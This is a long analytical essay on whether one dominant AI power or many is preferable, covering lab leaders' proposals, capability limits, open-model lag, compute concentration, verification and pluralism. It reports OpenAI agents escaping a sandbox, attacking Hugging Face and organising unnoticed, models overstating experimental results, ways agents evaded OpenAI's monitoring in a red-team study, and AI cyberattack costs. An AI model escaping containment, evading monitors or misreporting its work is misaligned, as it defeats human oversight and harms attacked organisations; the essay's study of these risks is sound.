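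*Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Altman expected OpenAI to decide within a year which path to promote. He acknowledged that both the agency and the merger would require large-scale coordination.

Altman's refusal to lose ground makes that coordination harder. While the labs keep racing, one of them could develop self-improving AI and be able to take the path he called terrible. The agency is also the only one of the three options that would let OpenAI stay independent without defeating everyone else. That gives Altman a commercial reason to prefer it, though people who fear concentrated power have good reasons to prefer it too.

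### Whether Hassabis and Yudkowsky hold those views

Hassabis has publicly called for both a "CERN" for AI and an inspection agency, whereas Altman's summary presented the two as alternatives. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that he would start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, followed by an international laboratory for AI safety research and perhaps one day an auditor like the IAEA. In 2025 he again proposed combining a joint research effort on AGI with an inspectorate.

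A joint laboratory could also exist alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Merging them would require Google to give up its most valuable research group, and in 2021 it refused even to give DeepMind more independence. Google has continued to compete at the frontier despite Hassabis's proposal.

The "Eliezer plan" is a poor description of what Yudkowsky wants. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he used burning all the world's GPUs to show how powerful a "pivotal act" would have to be, but said he did not advocate it. The group in his example would act once to prevent a catastrophe, whereas the company in Altman's version would use its wealth to dominate an industry.

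Yudkowsky now opposes building superintelligence at all. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026) marks a year since the book of the same name by recounting how OpenAI's agents escaped, cooperated to cheat and attacked other companies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, which would stop the leading company along with its rivals.

### Rules for the frontier and for older models

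In a Politico interview that month, Altman described two ways AI could go wrong, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation. People could lose control of it, or strict rules adopted in the name of safety could leave it in the hands of a few companies or one superpower. He wanted OpenAI to take a pragmatic middle position, in which society accepts limited harms in return for freedom but never accepts the risk of ruin.

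Altman therefore supported testing and limits for models at the frontier, but opposed licences for models one or two generations behind it, even if some bad things happened as a result. In 2023 he had also wanted to exempt less capable models, but below a fixed level of capability rather than one that moved with the frontier, as in 2026. Under a fixed limit, a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus would always need approval. Under his later rule, it would become exempt once two better generations existed, though it would be no less capable than before. Better defences might make that acceptable, but someone would have to check that they were in place.

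Altman also seemed to move away from the position in his 2024 article. He still wanted the United States to lead, but he objected to chip controls meant to keep AI's benefits for Americans. He pointed out that a developer could train a model in one country and send its weights to another over a network.

Sam Altman told John Collison, the host of Cheeky Pint, that the AI industry had done a poor job of explaining why the technology's possible harms were worth it. He said many people pictured a future in which they had no job and no control over their own lives (*Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, Cheeky Pint, 29 October 2026).

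### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

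Altman and Brockman's reason is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Developers might have no way to check an AI system's work even if it was trying to do what they wanted.

A limit relative to people would hold AI at a given level until someone showed that it was safe to go on, but the yearly cap on growth that OpenAI's leaders had mentioned in 2023 would let capability keep rising. If capability could be measured on a single scale, a cap of 50% a year would allow it to grow to about 58 times its starting level in ten years.

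Capability is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using tests such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and at 50% its perplexity is 2.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier but admitted that comparing scores between labs is hard. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a 25% chance, while another splits it in two and gives each half 50%. Both give the whole word the same chance, but their perplexity scores are 4 and 2. Labs can correct for this problem. Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity misses what a model gains by reasoning step by step. The score also doesn't show where to set a limit relative to people, who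 are already much worse than AI models at predicting text.

Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing. But they didn't say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. As written, their November proposal is an agreement among competitors, and Faisal notes that it gives governments no role. Altman may still want governments to be involved, since he had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September and favoured an international agency in October.

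If every lab kept to a limit like this, slower labs could catch up while the leaders waited, and no company could build an AI strong enough to disable the others. That would keep the number of AI companies from falling. But a lab that secretly broke the limit while the rest obeyed it could get further ahead than it would in an open race, so a voluntary promise is much weaker than inspections.

### What OpenAI did meanwhile

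OpenAI has slowed some of its own work. On 3 September, International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says The Next AI Models Will Be 'Sobering.'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tightened security and paused some frontier work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the November post, OpenAI's leaders said the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not passed the company's alignment tests.

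OpenAI's treatment of outside scrutiny is less clear. Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for giving confidential information to an outside organisation. Altman told Politico that he supported outside testing but that people had to respect confidentiality agreements. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting legitimate secrets or avoiding criticism without knowing what the researchers shared.

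OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to 龙. They expect to launch it by early 2027 and want it to support evaluators working inside the labs. They have not agreed on whether it should test models itself. This is the closest thing so far to Altman's inspectorate, but the companies it would oversee are creating it, and it would have no government backing.

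### Amodei on checking both companies and governments

Asked about Anthropic, Altman told Politico that some people in San Francisco wanted one lab to lock the technology up and hand out its benefits from above. According to 龙, some OpenAI employees had likewise taken the "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has connections with some of its central figures.

Amodei's published proposals do not support the charge. In January 2026 he listed AI companies, including his own, among the actors he feared. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cited the East India Company, which came to act like a state, as an example of how far corporate power can go.

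He proposed regulating frontier AI roughly as the American government regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release only if it found one of these risks unacceptable, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

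Amodei also wanted limits on the government. It would be barred from using fully autonomous weapons at home, and courts or a legal panel might be able to switch off such weapons abroad. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's. For instance, if a tax office used a frontier model to investigate a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper could use an equally capable one to respond.

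He relied on regulation and internal structures, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, to restrain companies. The trust gives the public no say, so people outside the company depend mostly on regulation that Congress has not passed.

### From testing models to slowing down

In June Amodei thought stronger measures might eventually be necessary, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". He changed his mind over the summer because of AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. In September he wrote that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

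He asked companies to admit independent evaluators, and democratic countries to coordinate the pace of AI and seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. That reasoning explains why the same pause could be more useful now, although he gives less credit to those who wanted time to prepare laws and institutions.

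Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objected that outside evaluators would either be paid by the industry and hope to join it, or be too poorly paid to keep up. Bank supervision works, he argued, because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

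In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answered part of this objection by proposing that the law require evaluators, along with risk assessments and independent tests. He also went further than he had in June by proposing that the government be able to block training and internal use as well as public release. This would matter for the balance of power because a company can gain a dangerous lead from a model it never sells.

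His newest proposal was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company with a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and was not a response to a particular incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

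In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain if companies applied them throughout takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

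These are median results from an uncertain model. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though this is probably a slight underestimate. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligence safe, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore prefer to pause AI research immediately and try to negotiate a deal with Beijing.

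Amodei calls his general strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI first, and he assumes that many actors will be able to build powerful AI. But he concedes that the strategy works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, when it could set an example from second place.

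### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI. Karpf reports that he responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. Musk has warned for a decade about other people controlling AI, including Hassabis and then Altman, but he has usually responded by adding a competitor. Each new competitor makes a single dominant company less likely but gives the others another reason to hurry.

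Zuckerberg has been more consistent about who should have AI. In July 2026 he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He argues that heavy regulation would burden new developers and protect established ones. Meta, however, publishes some models and withholds others. A personal AI that runs in Meta's data centres would also leave its user dependent on Meta.

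Axios described Altman as trying to be on both sides of this divide. His October interview fits that description, since he wanted strict tests for the newest models and almost none for the rest.

### Why the statements changed

The simplest explanation is that leaders changed their views because of new evidence. If so, they should do so soon after something goes wrong, rivals should shift at about the same time, and their proposals should address the problem. Amodei's change fits this well. He had called a substantial slowdown untenable in January and was still cautious in June, but he asked for one within two months of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already paused some work by then, so it was not simply following Anthropic. OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring also makes sense, because its agents had organised themselves unnoticed that summer.

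This evidence explains less of what Altman has said, because he and his colleagues had already suggested an international agency, a joint project and a limit on growth in 2023, before any of the incidents. The events of 2026 may have made him take these ideas more seriously.

If competition is the main cause, each leader should favour rules that burden their own company little. A good deal of evidence supports this. Altman prefers the path that keeps OpenAI independent, Zuckerberg praises openness while Meta is trying to catch up, and Amodei asks other companies to accept evaluators, as Anthropic has already agreed to do. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but adds, "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

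This explanation can fit almost anything. When a leading company asks for a slowdown, critics can say it wants to keep its lead, and when a trailing company does, they can say it wants to catch up. A better test is whether a company accepts disadvantages that its rivals avoid. Anthropic and OpenAI both did, but Anthropic's disadvantages seem small so far. Its 14-day wait is only 16% to 23% as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters), so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much harm.

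Some of Amodei's proposals are also hard to explain as self-interest. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws and opposing any rule that would protect AI companies from ordinary lawsuits. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would have less reason to accept fifty sets of rules and the risk of being sued.

If political pressure explains what lab leaders say, their statements should change depending on who can help or hurt them. Altman proposed licences for the most powerful models when Congress invited him to testify in May 2023. A year later, in an article for Washington readers, he stressed the contest with authoritarian states. In October 2026 he told Politico that the public clearly wanted a commitment from frontier developers. By then he had stopped giving money to political candidates, and Brockman had apologised to OpenAI's staff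 over a $25 million donation to a political group.

The November proposal suits those pressures. It reassures a worried public and the many lab employees who had asked for ways to slow AI down, and it includes no request for laws from an administration that prefers companies to regulate themselves. But Altman had told his staff in October that he favoured an international agency, which Trump has shown no wish to create. That counts against the idea that Altman says only what the White House wants to hear, although he also has to satisfy his employees.

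Politics explains the timing of Amodei's proposals better than their content. In June he described public hostility to unregulated AI as part of a "unique window of opportunity" for legislation. He then asked for more than the administration would accept, and Sacks accused him of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei may have timed his proposals for when he thought people would listen, but pressure from Washington would have pushed him towards a weaker plan.

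## Disagreements about facts and what the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

Part of the dispute over whether there should be one dominant AI power or many is about how AI develops rather than what people want, so measurement can help with it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is good on how far apart the public models are, but poor on whether an AI-run research programme could turn a lead of a few weeks into permanent dominance.

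### Whether leads grow or close

If the leading AI project keeps extending its lead, one actor will end up with dominant power, whatever anyone prefers. If rivals catch up within months, several actors will hold power, and plans that depend on one careful project being far ahead will fail.

The top-ranked American lab changed repeatedly in 2026. In June Anthropic led every other lab by nearly five points on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). By September Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 points and Meta had 48, according to a post by the firm in the archive of the newsletter The Code. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth at the start of September. Eight weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, though only selected users could try it. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, came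 third in November, behind the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A lab with Google's money and chips can evidently recover very fast. That says less about start-ups.

The lag of open-weight models is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka gets 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which shows no steady trend. The lag also grows each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and later grew to 93. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

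Other testers get somewhat different answers. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap between open-weight models and the frontier in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Tester | Open models measured | Ability | Lag |
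|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
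| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Overall | 3 months |

How far behind open models appear to be depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. Kimi K3 shows that a model can come close to the frontier on general tests and still be far behind at something that would matter in a conflict. When it appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American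 models did so in an average of 20 out of 41 attempts.

The gap may also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

All of these figures compare models that the public can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many staff doubt their companies can ever safely release their strongest internal models. If the labs stop releasing their best work, public rankings will no longer measure the lead. One recent case suggests that two companies share the lead in unreleased models, though it covers only cryptography. In early December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to upgrade their encryption, and *AI Makes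 Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the warning to unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Supporters of a democratic lead have the most to reconsider here, since Amodei's slowdown can last only as long as the lead. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, adds that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative, in which case even a real lead may bring less influence than Washington expects. The half-year lead in hacking ability also weakens the claim by some open-weight advocates that restrictions gain no time at all.

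### What the lag implies in "The Polarity Problem"

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered when AI will match people and how dangerous it will be, not how many AI powers will remain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper *The Polarity Problem* is still the most explicit forecasting tool. In its model of lag (L), attack time (A) and defence time (D), the first AI ends up alone if A < L + D.

They turn this into a probability in two ways. The simpler one ranks the lag, the attack time and the defence time by length. The first AI wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible rankings. In their illustration, those four have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 1% and 1%, which add up to the 92%. This is a minimum, because the attack can still succeed in the other two rankings, where it takes longest. For example, a six-day attack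 succeeds if the lag is five days and the defence takes four, since together they last nine days.

The other way is to give each time a bell-shaped distribution. If the lag (L) averages 60 days, the attack time (A) six and the defence time (D) three, a single survivor is almost certain. With invented averages of 15, 30 and 12 days, in the same order, and a standard deviation of three days for each, L + D − A averages −3 days with a standard deviation of √27 ≈ 5.2 days. It then has about a 28% chance of being above zero.

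L is the time between two takeoffs, and nobody knows how a gap in benchmark scores today translates into that. If L were Raschka's 93 days, the best open model could survive only an attack that took more than three months to prepare, whereas two labs two weeks apart might both survive one that took a month.

If the two takeoffs differ in length, with T₁ for the leader's and T₂ for the rival's, the condition becomes

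A < L + D + (T₂ − T₁).

A rival short of chips would probably have a longer takeoff than the leader, which would have the same effect as starting further behind. A rival that could copy the leader's methods might have a shorter one. The length of takeoff therefore still matters when it differs between the leader and the rival.

### Whether automated research makes a small lead decisive

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, and improvements made after initial training add roughly another factor of three. Once AI contributes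 about as much research effort as humans do, total research effort should grow at roughly AI's pace.

This would speed everyone up, so it does not by itself produce one winner. Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that a rival follows the same path L months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If AI capability doubles every three months, a leader with a three-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If automation cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead makes it about 90 times as capable. The main question is whether doubling times will shrink that much before rivals can copy the methods that shorten them.

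The best evidence that they might comes from *TasteVal* (2026), in which Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 decided what to try and what to conclude, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

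Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one humans had recently developed, which the models had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

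These results are compatible because choosing good experiments on a task that someone else has defined is easier than having the idea that opens up a new line of work, and because the two tests used different models. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether progress comes from deep insights or many small improvements, and tests like these make that question measurable. If progress is mostly a long series of well-chosen experiments, AI is already good at the work, but people may remain the bottleneck for longer if it depends on rare inventions.

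Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its rapid advance in mathematics. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

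Even a 20% chance within about two years is high enough that people who dismiss a sudden breakaway, as many open-weight advocates do, should have a plan for it. It doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's 2008 view that one project would leave everyone behind, because several labs would probably start automating their research at nearly the same time. Opponents of concentrated power can reasonably cite *TasteVal* to support Cotra's worry that today's close competition may not last.

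### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Many holders of AI can coexist if wide access helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, each additional holder is a danger, which strengthens the case for having only a few closely watched developers.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). So far, AI is only suspected of contributing to the increase in Japan.

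Using AI models for cyberattacks is cheap. UK AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. AISI and CAISI later found that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten tries. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result shows little more than that Kimi K3 can break into small, badly protected systems.

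Attackers can use a published security fix to locate the flaw it repairs, even though finding and fixing flaws is supposed to favor defenders. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates reached users, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. AI has shortened the time it takes to develop an attack, but not the time it takes to distribute and install a fix. For example, developers might publish a fix on Monday and an attacker might have a working exploit on Tuesday, while users get the update ten days later and a hospital installs it after a month.

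Patching faster can itself cause failures. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), described organisations racing to repair flaws that AI had found. The director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the NSA on such patching.

Defenders have evidence too. The British agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

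The encryption episode supports a middle position. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that AI companies privately disclosed weaknesses before the NSA issued its warning. Government agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) says the same of four papers that Anthropic published. One improves a future quantum computer's attack on new encryption standards, and the other three support the security of that kind of encryption. Defenders would have had no head start if an openly available model had found the weaknesses first, but the head start they got depended on two companies choosing to disclose what they knew.

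For now, well-run organisations can defend themselves against hacking, but slow ones can't. Open-weight advocates should therefore be more willing to delay the release of models with strong hacking skills and use the lag to prepare, as AISI suggests. The evidence also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for investment in resilience, since the lag will end whether or not anyone has prepared. None of this evidence concerns biological weapons or drones, where the balance between attack and defence could be quite different.

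### How concentrated computing power is

Concentrated computing power favours a few holders, and gives governments fewer places to watch. The 2025 figures for states, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, can be turned into an "effective number" of powers, a measure political scientists use for parties in a parliament. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.7.

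Two equal powers would score 2. Adding the remaining 10% barely changes the result, so the world is well short of bipolar in computing power.

The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. Total supply is growing quickly, but that growth doesn't show whether ownership is spreading. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

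More chips do not reliably produce a better model. The largest AI data centre operating in September was Colossus 2, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX, but Gul does not count SpaceX among the three companies at the American frontier. On Epoch AI's capability index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 the previous August, with perhaps one eleventh of the training computation. The estimate of GPT-5's training computation is speculative, and distillation may partly explain why Kimi K2.5 needed less.

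A shortage of chips thus seems to delay a capable follower by months but not shut it out. The shortage would hurt the follower more if power came to depend on how many copies of an AI a country can run, and the case for chip controls would then be stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would help prevent one government from dominating the others, but it would leave most of the world out of the arrangement.

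### Whether inspectors could verify an agreement

If states can monitor one another's AI development, several of them can agree to slow down while remaining independent. Otherwise, each has to race or hope that a friendly power wins.

The basic method is to watch the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of whatever they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that account for the snapshots. Say a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, they find at least one offender with a probability of

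1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Sampling works well, but only for chips on the register. If the 10,000 chips were smuggled, sampling would have no chance of finding them. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 15 megawatts, under 2% of what Colossus 2 uses, so satellite images might not reveal them either.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) combine six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined cheats.

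Better algorithms will make limits on AI training harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 370 in three years. A fixed threshold can already miss a lot, since Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations is about 170 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5. MIRI would restrict research into algorithms for this reason, but research is harder to inspect than chips, which can be counted.

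Even developers willing to monitor their own systems have trouble doing so. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, but it has since started.

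Hawks who call verification hopeless are too pessimistic about verifying very large training runs. Multilateralists who want a treaty that lasts decades have a harder problem, and should probably treat chip monitoring as a way to gain several years.

### What each camp assumes

The camps are less uniform than a table can show, and several have no settled view on some of these questions.

| Camp | Leads | AI research by AI | Widely held AI helps | Computing power | Verification |
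|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety thinkers | One project can get far ahead | Can make a small lead decisive | Attackers | Concentrated enough to police | Possible with strict controls |
| Frontier labs | Close now, but one lab could break away | Dangerous without limits | Attackers, at the frontier | Leaders disagree about restricting it | Possible with inspectors or evaluators |
| Advocates of distributed services | No settled view | Speeds up many services, though one owner might pull ahead | Defenders, if they prepare first | Little said | Possible with protected inspections |
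| Open-weight advocates | Rivals catch up within months | Unlikely to be decisive | Defenders, if they prepare | Unequal, which favours large defenders | Hard to enforce |
| Accelerationists who favour decentralisation | Competition erodes them | Divided | Defenders, if someone funds them | Buterin would allow a shared emergency brake | Buterin relies on hardware controls |
| Accelerationists who favour national dominance | America can stay ahead | No settled view | No settled view | America should supply the world, though they disagree about China | Little interest |
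| Multilateralists | A race could produce a decisive one | Could outrun safety testing | Attackers, without common rules | Concentrated enough to monitor | Possible |
| Supporters of a democratic lead | Chip controls can widen them | Can make a lead decisive | Whoever is ahead | Democracies can keep most of it | Doubtful for a complete ban |
| Opponents of concentrated power | Close now, but could widen suddenly | Can make a small lead decisive | Depends on who has access | Concentrated even with open weights | Auditors could look for hidden loyalties |

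## Disagreements about pluralism, legitimacy and trust

Two people could agree on every forecast about leads, automated research and inspections and still disagree about whether one dominant AI power or many would be better. One of them may think a variety of societies is worth having despite some drawbacks, or may refuse to live under a ruler nobody chose, however good the results. They may also trust different people. Arguments about polarity usually combine these reasons, so it helps to look at cases where only one applies.

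### A uniform world that people voted for

In one hypothetical case, every adult on Earth votes, the count is honest, and 80% choose a single way of life for everyone, with one language, one school curriculum and one set of family laws. A superintelligent AI carries out the result and keeps it in place, and even the losing 20% come to like it. Anyone who still objects probably values pluralism, the existence of many different ways of life.

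Some people value variety as a hedge against moral error. Bostrom argues this way when he worries that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it, as does Aschenbrenner when he remarks that nobody knows what the right values are. Others think variety is good in itself. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine goods conflict, so no single society can have all of them. The two views differ even if the voters certainly picked the best way of life. People who hold the first view would then have no reason to want any other, while those who hold the second would think the world had still lost something.

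The hedge also needs more than a large number of societies. Say that any society has a 30% chance of getting its values right. If ten societies choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

But on average only three of the ten succeed, so the average person is no better off than in a uniform world with a 30% chance. Variety helps only if people can recognise the better societies and move to or copy them. Ten AI-run states with closed borders would be multipolar but provide almost none of this benefit. A singleton that allowed free movement between very different regions could provide most of it for as long as it chose to keep allowing this.

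In most arguments for many AI powers, variety is a hedge. People who hold that view could consistently accept a uniform world later if AI first helped settle the moral questions. People who value variety for its own sake could not consistently accept uniformity even then. They also worry that cultures may grow alike, even without conquest, if children in fifty independent countries learn from the same three AI models.

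### A kind ruler whom nobody chose

Even if an AI, or a small group that controls one, took power without asking, then ended war, cured most diseases and left every culture alone, and everyone could see that it meant well, there would still be an objection about legitimacy, meaning whether it had the right to rule.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could give a harsh order at any time. Rost (2026) applies this idea to superintelligence in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI governor would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

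Pettit accepts a state that coerces its citizens if they share control over it equally. A tax office takes money from people every year, which a kind master may never do, but citizens can appeal against its decisions and vote out the government behind it.

Having many AI powers would not by itself stop people from depending on a government they cannot challenge. A fisherman who lives on an income from an AI government depends on its goodwill. If there are ten such governments, he is better off if he can move to another, but one of them has to accept him, and he may not be able to challenge that one either.

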